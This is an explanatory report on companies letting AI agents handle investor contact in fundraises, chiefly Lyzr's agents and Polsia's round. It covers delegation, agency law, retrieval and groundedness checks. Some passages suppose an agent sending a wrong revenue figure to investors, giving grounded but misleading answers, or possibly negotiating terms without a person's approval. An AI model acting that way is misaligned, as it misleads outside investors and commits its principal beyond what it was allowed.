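# AI agents that act for a company towards investors and other outsiders: what is delegated and what oversight remains

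## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a company?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a database, that takes several steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one. Some companies now let agents deal with people outside the firm, and the best-known cases are fundraises. Lyzr, which sells AI agents to large businesses, used one of its own to answer investors' questions in 2025 and 2026, according to The Next Web's *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*. Another startup, Polsia, also used an agent in its 2026 fundraise.

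An investor, a regulator or another founder who reads a headline about an agent that "ran" a fundraise would still want to know what the company handed over to the agent and what its people continued to control.

### From chatbot to agent

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products and applied four tests rather than add another definition. The system has to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into smaller ones, change things in the world through its tools, and handle vague instructions.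 In practice, they looked for systems that could use tools at least three times without help and could write to a computer as well as read from it.

When a founder asks a chatbot for an email to an investor, the chatbot writes the text and the founder edits it, sends it or throws it away. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a person has to interpret such output and act on it, which reduces the harm a bad answer can do. An agent instead gets a goal, such as "arrange meetings with funds that back logistics software". It searches a database of investors, picks names, writes to them, reads the replies and writes again. Each result goes back into the model as new input, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or someone stops it.

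To tell agents from chatbots, it is more useful to look at how a company has set up a system than at the system's features. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of agents, defines chatbots as lacking tools and a memory that persists between conversations. That no longer sorts products very well, since 12 of the 30 systems in the index of Staufer and colleagues are chat applications with tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates two settings. The tools determine what the agent can do at all, and the configuration determines how far it gets before a person steps in. A model without access to a mail account cannot send mail, however capable it is. If it has access, one company may let it send messages directly, while another may require a founder to approve every draft.

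*ASTELD* requires an agent to act without human approval of each step, so on a strict reading the company whose drafts wait for approval does not have one. The wider usage suits this report better, because the model works out the steps in both companies and an outsider would want to know how much approval remains.

### How a startup raises money

Young companies have to hire staff, rent offices and buy equipment, and almost all of them need outside capital to do so (Ralston, 2016, *A Guide to Seed Fundraising*). They get it from individual investors ("angels") or venture capital funds, usually in return for shares. Most early ("seed") rounds take 4 to 12 weeks from first meeting to close, according to *Demystifying the Fundraising Process*, a guide for founders by the law firm Baker Botts. Later rounds can close in 30 days, but most take longer, sometimes several months.

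Fundraising begins with a list of investors who back companies of the right stage and sector. Nothing leaves the company at this point, and the founder can change the list at will. The company then contacts investors through an introduction or a cold message, with a few lines about itself, and each investor decides whether to reply. The company can't take back a message once the investor has read it, but a clumsy one usually loses only that investor's interest. A good one can lead to an offer even before the company starts raising money. Roache (2024), in *How dataroomHQ raised $3.5M through a cold LinkedIn message*, interviewed a founder who received one soon after writing to an investor in December 2022, when he was not yet raising.

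Interested investors then see the pitch deck, a short set of slides on the product, the market and the team. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025) advises founders to treat it as a teaser, because the only aim of the first meeting is to get a second. In the meetings and emails that follow, investors ask how the company makes money, who its customers are and what it expects to earn. After each answer, they decide whether to keep going. An angel may commit after two or three conversations, while a fund typically wants four to six meetings or more. The company can issue a new deck or correct an answer, but the investor keeps the old version and may compare the two.

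Serious investors also ask for the data room, a restricted online folder of company documents. Carta's *Data rooms* lists revenue projections, financial records and proof of who owns the intellectual property among the contents. Investors use these documents for due diligence, their check of the company before they invest. Due diligence deals mostly with the business at first, and later also covers contracts, employment agreements and liabilities. Investors also use the documents to write a memo for discussion with their colleagues, as a16z's *The Insider’s Guide to Data Rooms* explains. The company decides who gets in and can shut off access later, but people who have already read the documents will still know what was in them.

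An investor who wants to go ahead issues a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions. The two sides then negotiate the valuation, board seats, and who gets paid first if the company is sold. Most of a term sheet is not binding, so either side can still walk away from the price. However, Strictly Business Law Blog's *Venture Capital Term Sheet Negotiation* notes that in the National Venture Capital Association's model term sheet, the confidentiality and "no-shop" clauses bind even if the deal never completes. The no-shop clause bars the company and its founders from soliciting other investment offers, so if the deal collapses, they have lost weeks they could have spent looking for other investors.

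Lawyers turn the term sheet into binding contracts, the parties sign, and the investor wires the money. After that, undoing the deal generally requires the other side's consent or a legal claim. The company now reports to its new shareholders. It can correct a mistaken update, but some shareholders may already have acted on it.

Real funding rounds do not always follow this order. The founder Roache interviewed had his term sheet before he talked to any other investor, and the formal raise still took two to three months. He received $5 million in commitments but accepted only $3.5 million, partly to keep control of the valuation.

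### Preparing, speaking and committing

Across these steps, a company can give an agent three kinds of work. Preparing means drafting and analysis that stay inside the company, such as listing investors, writing the first version of a deck or sorting documents. Speaking means communicating with outsiders, such as by sending a first message or answering a question about revenue. Committing means agreeing to terms, signing or paying.

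A company that delegates work to an AI agent decides separately how much control to keep. It may let the agent speak for it but require a person to approve each message before it is sent. Or it may only have someone review the logs of what the agent has already sent.

A company can keep an agent from communicating with outsiders by not giving it an email account. Letting the agent communicate while keeping it from committing the company is harder, because both may be done with the same tool. *The Handshake Deal Protocol*, which the startup investor Y Combinator wrote for its own companies, describes such a commitment. After an investor says "I'm in", the startup replies by email or text with the exact amount and terms and asks for confirmation. If the investor answers yes, the two have a handshake deal. An agent with access to email can carry out the startup's part of this exchange, and its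 message will go out like any other unless someone has built a check for it.

The formality of selling shares at a fixed price gives some protection, because lawyers are involved and can check the agent's words before the company signs. Very early rounds often use a SAFE instead, a short agreement under which the investor pays now and usually receives shares on the terms of a later round. Roache's founder called a SAFE "pretty much free" to execute, which also means that fewer professionals read it.

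In an invented example, a startup earns $40,000 a month from subscriptions, so its annual recurring revenue (ARR, the monthly figure times twelve) is $480,000. Its agent mistakenly counts a contract that has not started yet, gets $50,000 a month, and writes an ARR of $600,000. The $10,000 monthly error has become a $120,000 error in ARR.

A founder who spots a wrong figure in a draft can fix it in a minute. If the agent has already emailed that figure to an investor, the founder has to send a correction, and the investor has learned that the company's numbers need checking. Underscore VC, a venture fund, warns founders that inconsistent data is a red flag. If the agent has given the same answer to forty investors, the founder has forty corrections to send, and some recipients will already have copied the figure into memos that the startup never sees.

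Now suppose one of them offers to invest $2 million at a valuation of twenty times ARR. The wrong figure puts the company's value at $12 million before the new money, and the right one puts it at $9.6 million, so the investor would get 14.3% of the shares instead of 17.2%. If due diligence turns up the error after the term sheet is signed, the investor can cut the price or leave, and a no-shop clause will have kept the startup from looking for other investors. If the error turns up after the purchase agreement is signed, the investor has already transferred the money. The investor may then have a claim for breach of contract if the revenue figure is among the agreement's formal assurances of fact. The agent's error stays at $120,000 of ARR, but at each stage more people have relied on it and given up more because of it.

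### The company, the agent and the outside party

The vocabulary for these relationships comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The principal is the person or company an agent acts for. The outside party (lawyers say "third party") is the person or company that receives the agent's messages, such as an investor, customer or supplier. The legal sense of "agent" is narrower than the technical one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software does not consent, and, as Riedl and Desai add, it cannot face the fines or criminal penalties that help deter misconduct by human agents.

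Riedl and Desai also observe that computer science has mostly considered two parties, the agent and the person who gives it a goal. This leaves out the outside party, whose position is the weakest of the three. The startup picks the model, writes the instructions, selects the documents and can read the logs. The investor makes none of these choices and sees only the messages, so they would not see an instruction such as "do not discuss customer losses unless asked".

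Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates principals, whose instructions the model should weigh, from other people in a conversation, whose interests still count. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. An investor could be either a principal or a non-principal. An investor whose email the agent reads is a non-principal, but one who types questions into a chat page on the startup's website looks like a "user". Anthropic counts users among the principals, though the model should trust them less than the business that deployed it. Anthropic also tells the model to assume that users may not be able to see that business's instructions. The document sets out what Anthropic intends, and the company concedes that its models may not always behave that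 way.

Legal writing on agency has focused more on hidden principals than on hidden agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an outsider who cannot judge who will perform a contract because they do not know whom the agent represents, or that there is a principal. In a fundraise, the investor knows who the principal is, because they are there to assess the company, but they may not know whether software wrote a message or whether anyone at the company read it before it was sent. With a human representative, the outsider can at least rely on an old expectation, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites from a legal treatise, that an agent deals honestly with both the principal and third parties.

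Investors can cope with this better than most outsiders. They can insist on meeting the founder, take weeks to check the documents, and bring their own lawyers. A customer who asks a company's agent about a refund has none of these protections and will probably act on the first answer.

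## What did AI agents do in the Lyzr and Polsia fundraises?

Lyzr and Polsia both say that an agent handled much of the early contact with investors. Both also involved people at the end of the process, although Polsia's founder has described his own part in two different ways. Almost every figure comes from the companies, and both sell AI agents, so a good story about the fundraise also promotes their products. Lyzr's case is easier to check because the company used agents in two rounds and published two accounts of how it built the first agent.

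### Agent Sam and the 2025 Series A

Siva Surendira and Anirudh Narayan founded Lyzr in 2023. On July 10, 2025, the company announced that an agent called Sam was helping it raise a Series A, usually a startup's first large round after seed funding. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Lyzr Flips the Script on Funding* (2025) reprints the press release, which invited investors to contact Sam directly and begin their due diligence with the agent. Lyzr reported $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue and 60 paying customers. It also mentioned "early interest already committed", so some investors had apparently committed before the company announced the agent publicly.

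Twelve days later, Lyzr's *How We Built Agent Sam to Raise $15M Series A Funding* (2025) described the preparation. An employee and the chief financial officer spent weeks going through past conversations with investors to find the most common questions. They wrote an answer to each, added background, and set limits on what Sam could reveal. Colleagues then tried to get the agent to make mistakes before any investor saw it. In the press release, Lyzr had said that Sam would respond to diligence queries, but the employee describes a narrower job, answering the questions investors ask before due diligence starts.

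Lyzr's *The Fundraising Agent Playbook* (2025) gives the fullest description of what investors saw. The company published it in November as a guide for founders who might build a similar agent with its software. Investors arrived at a web page through an email, a LinkedIn post or an introduction. The page showed Lyzr's revenue, its customers' logos and a 12-minute recorded interview in which Sam questioned the chief executive. Investors could then type their own questions to Sam. Those who wanted to go further filled in a form, which notified Lyzr's staff, and qualified investors got access to a data room with growth figures, the customer pipeline, financial projections and a list of shareholders.

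Lyzr says that more than 30 "qualified" investors dealt with Sam and that 10 of them reached due diligence. The founders took over for hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if Google copied the product, and negotiated valuation, board seats and payout rights themselves. Narayan explained, "No one is writing a US$2 million check without talking to the founder."

In October 2025, Lyzr announced that it had raised $8 million, a figure also given in *Lyzr Raises $8M Series A Led to Build Agentic Operating Systems* by Benhamou Global Ventures, one of the investors. The venture fund Rocketship.VC led the round, Accenture and several others joined, and Henry Ford III, a director at Ford Motor Company, took a seat on Lyzr's board. The press emphasized the agent more than Lyzr's founders did. Vishwakarma's *No pitch decks. No investor calls* reports that the final commitments came through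 traditional channels, which contradicts its own headline. Lyzr's playbook also puts the pitch deck first on its list of documents for an agent.

Lyzr does not say how many of the ten investors in due diligence went on to invest, or how many of the eventual shareholders first met the company through Sam. At least one shareholder, Accenture, did not need the introduction, because it was already a client in July and was also selling projects built on Lyzr's software for a share of the revenue.

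### The March 2026 round

Lyzr raised money again five months later, taking $14.5 million from a group led by Accenture at a valuation of $250 million, according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). This was five times the October valuation, which must have been about $50 million.

By then, Accenture was a client, a reseller and a shareholder. In October, it had also announced a plan to work with Lyzr to bring agents to banks and insurers, according to PYMNTS's *Lyzr Valuation Jumps to $250 Million as Enterprises Deploy AI Agents*. These ties gave it better ways to learn about Lyzr's business than a chat page.

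In a LinkedIn post that summer, quoted in *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B After Its Own AI Agent* (Chowdhry, 2026), Lyzr credited Agent Sam with its Series A and a newer agent with its Series B. The post doesn't mention the March round. Yet Lyzr's valuation rose fivefold in that round and only doubled in the Series B, for which the company claims the most help from an agent. Something other than an agent can therefore raise Lyzr's valuation very quickly, though the agent may still have helped in the Series B, since smaller companies can grow faster.

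### SivaClaw and the Series B

On July 9, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Lyzr was raising about $100 million at a valuation of $500 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026) relays the story, including a claim from unnamed sources that investors had shown $400 million of interest. The Next Web attributes the $400 million figure to Lyzr itself, along with the claims that more than 130 investors asked questions and that the agent helped draft dozens of investment memos.

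Reports differ on which agent did this. The Next Web calls it Agent Sam, but Lyzr, which is probably the better source, says in the LinkedIn post that it built a new agent, SivaClaw, for the Series B. How SivaClaw works is less clear. *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million* (Ellison, 2026) describes its design in detail, but the databases, language model and claimed time savings all match what Lyzr had published about Agent Sam eight months earlier. Ellison's byline is also labelled "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI system wrote the article. Lyzr may have reused Agent Sam's design for SivaClaw, but the article is poor evidence that it did.

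The reports also disagree on whether SivaClaw approached investors or waited for them to make contact. Chowdhry writes that it managed the early outreach, while SiliconANGLE reports that it processed inbound queries. If it did manage the outreach, investors may have received unrequested messages from software. Inc. Russia adds that SivaClaw tracked which slides of the pitch deck investors spent the longest on. The founders could use this to learn what worried an investor before the investor asked about it.

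The memos are the most unusual part because investors normally write these themselves. SiliconANGLE describes SivaClaw's memos as explanations of why a fund should back a startup. If funds used these drafts, the company's agent wrote part of what was supposed to be the funds' internal discussion. The memos may instead have been closer to a longer pitch, with investors writing their own as usual. Lyzr has published the number of memos but not what investors did with them.

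The $400 million is a total for investor interest, which can mean anything from a signed commitment to a friendly reply, and none of the reports includes Lyzr's definition of what it counted. The average across 130 investors is about $3 million, but a few large funds could easily account for most of the total. The published accounts contain no evidence that the $400 million consisted of handshake deals.

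#### Did the round close?

Chowdhry wrote on July 11, 2026, two days after the Bloomberg story, that Lyzr "has closed" the round. The Next Web reported that Lyzr called the round on track rather than closed, and Inc. Russia and Ellison also treat it as unfinished. The confusion may come from Lyzr's LinkedIn post, which said SivaClaw "did not close the round either. People did." That sounds like a finished deal, but Lyzr could also have been describing how it divides work between people and the agent.

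None of these accounts names a lead investor. The lead usually negotiates the price and invests the most, so its name would be the simplest outside confirmation that an investor had agreed to a $500 million valuation. Lyzr named the lead when it announced each of its two earlier rounds. Until it names one for this round, the $100 million and $500 million figures are best read as Lyzr's goals.

The table sets out who did what in the two rounds for which Lyzr credits an agent.

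| Step | Series A, 2025 (Agent Sam) | Series B, 2026 (SivaClaw) | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard answers | People: the finance chief and a colleague | Not known | Lyzr |
| First contact with investors | Agent, in part | Agent, though reports differ on whether it wrote first | Vishwakarma; Chowdhry; SiliconANGLE |
| Answering early questions | Agent | Agent | Lyzr; The Next Web |
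| Tracking which slides investors read | Not known | Agent | Inc. Russia |
| Drafting investment memos | Not known | Agent | The Next Web |
| Giving access to the data room | Automated after an application, with a notice to staff | Not known | Lyzr |
| Negotiating terms | People | People | Lyzr; Inc. Russia |
| Closing the deal | People | People, if it has closed | Vishwakarma; Chowdhry |

Lyzr let its agents prepare and speak but kept the power to commit the company. Every row in the table depends on Lyzr's account, even where the source is a news outlet, because the outlets got their information from the company or from people close to the deal.

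### Polsia's round

Polsia announced in May 2026 that it had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation. It also ran a live public dashboard, which gave outsiders more information than Lyzr's private conversations with investors did, although Polsia still decided what the dashboard displayed.

Polsia's founder seems to have done more than sign documents. He has said that he "just showed up for signatures", but also that he joined the final calls with investors. Those calls can decide a deal, since investors use them to settle their remaining doubts and to judge the founder. If he had only signed, Polsia's agent would have had to agree on a price with investors, which would make it far more independent than Lyzr's.

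Some press reports go further and say that the AI negotiated the terms. This could mean that the agent proposed a valuation, weighed the investor's counteroffer and accepted it, in which case the company had delegated the most consequential decision in the fundraise. It could also mean that the founder decided the price himself and the agent only wrote up the terms and sent them. Both would look the same to an investor receiving the messages. An outsider would need the messages, the agent's instructions and a record of what the founder approved to tell which happened.

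| Step | Who did it | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the final calls | Agent, by implication | The founder, in saying that he "just showed up for signatures" |
| Final calls | The founder took part | The founder, in a different statement |
| Negotiating terms | Not known | Some press reports credit the AI |
| Signing | The founder | The founder |

### Do Lyzr's figures add up?

The most obvious problem is the size of the Series A. In July 2025, less than two weeks after announcing that the round was underway, Lyzr called Sam "the key to raising our $15M Series A round". The playbook repeated the $15 million figure in November, after the company had announced $8 million. The larger figure may have been the target. The March 2026 round raised $14.5 million, but it came too late to explain the July statement. Lyzr was using numbers to advertise its agent's accuracy, yet it misstated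 the size of its own round, or at least never explained the difference.

Lyzr's claim about time has a similar flaw. According to the playbook, Sam cut the time spent on repetitive questions by 90%, "from 120+ hours to 40 hours total", but a fall from 120 hours to 40 is a reduction of two thirds. Even from 180 hours, the highest figure Lyzr gives for a typical fundraise, the reduction would be 78%.

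The 120 hours may also be the wrong baseline. Lyzr assumes that founders answer questions for 10 to 15 hours a week over two to three months, but Narayan told the press that Sam reduced "the typical one-month fundraising cycle to just two weeks". At the same weekly rate, a one-month cycle would take between 43 and 65 hours. Lyzr says it spent 40 hours with Sam's help, so the agent would have saved between 3 and 25 hours. The weeks the finance chief and his colleague spent preparing Sam would exceed that saving, unless Lyzr already counts them in the 40 hours. In the playbook, Lyzr also promises founders savings of more than 20 hours a week, which is more than the 10 to 15 hours it says the questions take. That figure may include savings from the additional agents that Lyzr encourages founders to build.

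The two-week cycle is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Lyzr launched the Series A publicly on July 10 and announced the result in October. Companies often wait before they announce a round, so the main negotiations could have taken two weeks, but Narayan did not say what start and end dates he used. For the Series B, Ellison reports that the time fell from a typical five or six months to eight weeks. Ellison's baseline is much longer than Narayan's, and the same article describes the round as unfinished.

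Lyzr describes Sam's share of the work in three ways. It says the agent handled more than 80% of the questions that come before due diligence and 60 to 70% of "investor interactions". Elsewhere in the same playbook, it says the agent handled 60 to 70% of the whole "process". All three claims could be true, because they measure different things. An agent could answer four out of five routine questions and still have little effect on whether anyone invested. The claim about questions before due diligence is the least impressive, but it is the only one that Lyzr could check by counting from its logs without much argument.

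Investors ask about revenue first, and the playbook's model answer for an agent gives monthly recurring revenue of $125,000 "growing 35% month-over-month". This appears to be Lyzr's own figure, because twelve times $125,000 is the $1.5 million that the company had announced. In the same answer, monthly revenue was $75,000 a quarter earlier, which means it grew 67% in three months, or about 19% a month on average. At 35% a month, it would have grown to almost two and a half times its starting level. The 35% may describe only the latest month, since another example in the playbook shows revenue rising from $92,000 to $125,000 in that month. Even so, an investor who heard only "35% month-over-month" would overestimate growth over the quarter.

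Later figures suggest that this growth did not last. In July, Lyzr said it was on track for $2 million in ARR by the end of the quarter. But Vishwakarma's report on the October announcement still gives $1.5 million, as does the investor page in the November playbook, which labels the figure "Live ARR". At 35% growth a month, ARR would have been about $5 million by then. Perhaps Lyzr did not update the figures it gave to the press and displayed on its page, in which case investors were reading an old number labelled as current.

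In March 2026, Lyzr claimed in a press release (EIN Presswire, *Lyzr AI Raises Series A+ at $250 Million Valuation*) that its revenue had risen by more than 300% in each of the previous two quarters. Two quarters of 300% growth would multiply revenue by 16. Applied to ARR of $1.5 million, that would give $24 million, more than three times Lyzr's $7 million target for early 2026. However, one large consulting contract can raise quarterly revenue without changing ARR. Lyzr did not publish the amounts behind the percentages, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this explains the difference.

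None of this shows that Sam or SivaClaw gave an investor a false answer. People wrote the press releases and the playbook. But the agents draw on documents that the same people prepare, and an agent that accurately repeats a company's figures will also repeat any errors in them.

### How much can a seller's own fundraise prove?

Lyzr wants readers to conclude that its agents can be trusted with important work. A successful fundraise would support this if the agent had caused the success, but the founders are careful about claiming that it did. Narayan said that in the Series A the agent "helped start conversations, it didn't close them", and that a campaign would fall short without a solid business behind it.

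He also called the agent "a great marketing channel", according to Vishwakarma, which may best explain how it helped. An AI company that raises money with its own AI gets press coverage, and some investors probably contacted Lyzr because they had read about the experiment or wanted to try the agent. This effect depends on novelty, so a logistics startup that used the same software next year would not get the same coverage and could not expect the agent to attract 130 investors.

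Demand for shares in AI companies was also very strong. Inc. Russia compares Lyzr with Lovable, a Swedish startup whose software builds apps from written descriptions (Lyzr used it to make Sam's web page). Lovable was in talks to raise $300 million at a valuation of $13.2 billion, twice its valuation about half a year earlier. Investors wanted to put money into companies like these whether or not an agent answered their questions. A $500 million valuation would be about 71 times Lyzr's $7 million ARR target. Investors who pay that much are betting on growth over many years, so quick replies to their emails can't have been the main attraction.

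Another problem is that the public hears mostly about fundraises that went well. If another startup gave the job to an agent and investors lost interest, it had no reason to publish a playbook. Two successes in fifty attempts would be much weaker evidence than two in two, and nobody has published the number of attempts.

A company could test the method properly without much trouble. It could randomly split interested investors into two groups, have the agent answer one and the founders answer the other, and compare how many in each group asked for a second meeting. It would also need to check a sample of the answers given to each group against its accounts. Lyzr had over 130 interested investors in 2026, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Instead, it published how many investors its agents dealt with, but not how many answers were wrong or how often a founder had to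 correct one.

The companies reply that investors could judge the agent for themselves because they saw it at work. Lyzr made this argument from the start, saying in the July 2025 release that Sam gave investors direct access to the same capabilities Lyzr sells to large businesses. The argument has some merit. Most startups show investors a rehearsed demonstration, but someone who talks to Sam can ask an awkward question and check the answer against the data room. If Sam had kept inventing customers, it would probably have embarrassed Lyzr in front of investors. Polsia can make a similar case, since its investors were backing a company whose agent had been writing to them.

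But each investor saw only one conversation. If the agent got one answer in fifty wrong, most investors would have noticed nothing, and only Lyzr had the logs needed to count the errors. Investors also weren't testing the agent on the work that customers buy it for. Lyzr advises founders to start with 20 to 30 standard questions, all about a single company whose staff can check every answer in advance. Lyzr's customers want agents for billing and compliance, which involve thousands of cases with no answers written beforehand. In its LinkedIn post, Lyzr complained that most business AI impresses a boardroom and then "stalls the week it meets real data". An investor's good conversation with SivaClaw is closer to a boardroom demonstration than to a test on real data.

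## How does a fundraising agent answer an investor?

A fundraising agent answers most questions by looking up material that the company's staff prepared and using a language model to turn it into a reply. Lyzr has explained this in far more detail for Agent Sam than for its newer tool, SivaClaw, although Inc. Russia reports that Lyzr plans to release SivaClaw's source code. Lyzr's playbook gives the example question "How's your revenue trending and who are your customers?", which Sam answers using its instructions, a store of documents and live business records.

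### From question to reply

Sam's standing instructions go to the model with every question. They set out its role and tone, what it may disclose, and when it should hand the conversation to a person (escalation). If an investor asks about a lawsuit the instructions don't cover, the model has to guess whether it may discuss it. The model can also fail to follow a written rule. In a post about its newer safety settings, Lyzr (2026) concedes that models interpret prompts "probabilistically" and that long conversations weaken instructions. The most interested investors often talk to an agent longest, so the company's limits may be least reliable with them.

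Before it looks anything up, Sam checks whether its instructions allow it to share revenue data. This is safer than checking afterwards, because once a confidential passage has reached the model, little except the model's instructions keeps it out of the reply. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study of software that fetched documents before checking permissions. The software exposed unauthorized material in 86.1% of base queries.

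A check by topic can also miss what several answers reveal together. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can infer sensitive facts by combining harmless passages from several documents, and an investor can do the same with an agent's answers. Suppose an agent says at different times that monthly revenue is $125,000, that the largest customer accounts for 40% of it, and that this customer is a certain bank. The rules might allow each answer, but an investor who combines them learns that the bank pays $50,000 a month.

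It is safer to keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach. Lyzr advises founders to upload an anonymized cap table, the list of who owns how much of the company. But Lyzr also connects the agent to Carta, where companies keep the full list, so anonymizing the file protects shareholders only if the connection also leaves out their names.

Once permission is settled, Sam queries Stripe, a payment processor. In the playbook's example, Stripe returns monthly recurring revenue (MRR) of $125,000, up from $92,000 a month earlier. Sam can also query HubSpot for the sales pipeline. Live queries reduce the risk of quoting an old figure, but the result can still be wrong, since Stripe's figure might leave out a large customer that pays by bank transfer, for instance. If the connection fails, the agent may use a figure from its documents instead, and the investor won't know that it is several months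 old unless the reply includes the date.

Sam answers the part of the question about customers using retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in Sam's documents and gives them to the model before it answers. When staff upload a pitch deck or a financial statement, Lyzr's software cuts it into short passages, and an "embedding" model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software does the same with the investor's question. Qdrant, a database built for such lists, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The employee who built Sam kept Lyzr's default database and embedding model, according to Lyzr's account of the build.

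A retrieved passage can match the question in meaning and still be wrong or out of date. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that retrieved documents can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or badly ranked, and that adding more of them can dilute the model's attention. If last year's deck is still in the document store, it may match the question as well as this year's, and the agent may name a customer that has since left.

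The model then writes the reply. In the playbook, Sam gives the revenue figure, names Accenture, AWS and AirAsia as customers, and offers a case study. Lyzr tested three models for this job in 2025 and found that GPT-4o sometimes mixed up financial metrics and that Gemini 2.5's replies stayed too casual even after several instructions. It chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned better about financial data and was more conservative when uncertain. Lyzr gave no scores, and newer models have superseded all three, so the comparison doesn't show which model a founder should use now.

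Lyzr logs every conversation and tells founders to review the logs weekly. An investor may therefore have had a wrong answer for a week before anyone at the company reads it. The investor may also have a copy, because Lyzr's design for the chat page included a button for exporting the conversation. The review takes time, which a founder should subtract from any time the agent saves. The log has to include the passages and live data that the model received. Otherwise the founder can see that an answer was wrong but not whether to fix a document, a connection or an instruction.

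Some questions should reach a person before the agent answers. Lyzr says its safety features flag sensitive questions for human review, but this only works if the software recognizes them. If it misses one, the investor gets an improvised answer on a subject the founder wanted to handle. Flagging too many would leave the founder answering most questions personally again.

### What people write beforehand

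The agent needs to improvise less if staff have already written good answers. In the playbook, each expected question gets an answer, some context, proof, and a limit on disclosure that Lyzr calls a "guardrail". For the question about revenue and growth, the answer is current revenue and the growth rate. The context attributes 60% of the growth to large companies that expanded their use of the product and 40% to mid-sized customers. The proof is revenue for earlier quarters and a projection for the next. The guardrail tells the agent to share only totals and refer questions about individual contracts to the chief executive.

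Lyzr suggests that each entry also cover likely follow-up questions, such as what is driving growth. A founder who has never raised money can start from Y Combinator's standard list of investor questions. This preparation is tedious, but it lets the finance chief check each figure once, before any investor sees it.

Under the playbook, founders negotiate valuation, board seats and liquidation preferences (payout rights) themselves, as Lyzr's founders did. They also handle discussions of pro-rata rights, which let an investor buy into later rounds to keep the same percentage of the company, and founder vesting, the schedule on which founders earn their own shares. Founders also take questions about the company's intellectual property.

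The boundary between stating facts and negotiating is hard to draw in practice. An investor could ask "What was your valuation last time?", which is a question about a past fact, and then "Would you accept $40 million?", which opens a negotiation. If the agent answers the second question with "that sounds reasonable", it weakens the founder's position even though it hasn't agreed to anything.

Lyzr has been less careful about these limits in its marketing. In *Agent Sam*, its listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Lyzr calls Sam "fully autonomous", whereas the playbook tells founders that they "stay in control". The playbook's wording is closer to the system Lyzr describes.

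### How a grounded answer can mislead

Before a reply goes out, a groundedness check can test whether the retrieved documents or data support it. According to Lyzr's product page *Hallucination Manager*, the company's verification uses its own software and a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes how that service takes the source material, the question and the reply, and scores the reply for grounding and relevance. The company using the service sets a minimum for each score, such as 0.7, and the service blocks replies that fall below either minimum.

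In AWS's example, a user asks for the capital of Japan, and the source lists London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. The reply "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true but gets a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the question. The software checks a reply's accuracy only against the source it receives, so if a founder has uploaded the wrong revenue figure, a reply that repeats it should pass.

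Lyzr lets companies set how strict the check is with a slider from 0 to 1. It also offers "reflection", in which the model compares its draft with facts and policies the company has provided and revises the draft if it conflicts with them. Lyzr advertises "99% verification accuracy" for its tools, but even a perfect groundedness check would pass some misleading answers.

The playbook's revenue figures are a good example. The latest month and the latest quarter already gave different growth rates, and the projection for the next quarter adds a third:

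| Period | MRR at the start | MRR at the end | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | $92,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| Latest quarter | $75,000 | $125,000 | 19% |
| Next quarter (projected) | $125,000 | $180,000 | 13% |

The calculation assumes that each quarterly figure is the MRR at the end of that quarter and that the latest month is the last of its quarter. If so, MRR grew by only about 11% a month in the first two months of the quarter and then jumped in the third. A single large contract could cause such a jump.

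Suppose an investor asks how fast revenue is growing, and the agent replies that it is "growing 35% month-over-month". The reply is grounded, because its wording comes from the prepared answer, and relevant, because it addresses the question. But an investor who takes 35% as a continuing rate would expect MRR of about $308,000 at the end of the next quarter, whereas the company projects $180,000. Over a year, growth of 35% a month would multiply revenue by almost 37, while the 13% a month implied by the company's projection would multiply it by a little over four.

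Elsewhere in the playbook, Sam states the same fact more clearly, as "up 35% from last month". This wording shows that the figure covers one month but still omits the slower growth over the quarter.

A strict check could even score the worse answer higher. AWS's "Classic" setting lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The 19% average isn't in Lyzr's example, so an agent that calculated it to give the investor a fuller picture could score lower than one that repeated the 35%. The "Standard" setting allows for reasoning in replies, but it wouldn't require the agent to mention the average.

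Checks of this kind detect invented claims but not omissions. The faithfulness test in *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, deliberately ignores omissions because an incomplete answer "invents nothing". That is a sensible way to measure whether a model makes things up, but a founder shouldn't take a pass to mean that an investor got all the relevant information. According to *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, content that is factually correct but misleading by omission is underexplored.

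More rigorous methods have the same limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. These methods do better with arithmetic. The survey reports that VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Such a tool could stop an agent from falsely claiming 60% growth, but not from citing a correct figure for an unusually good month.

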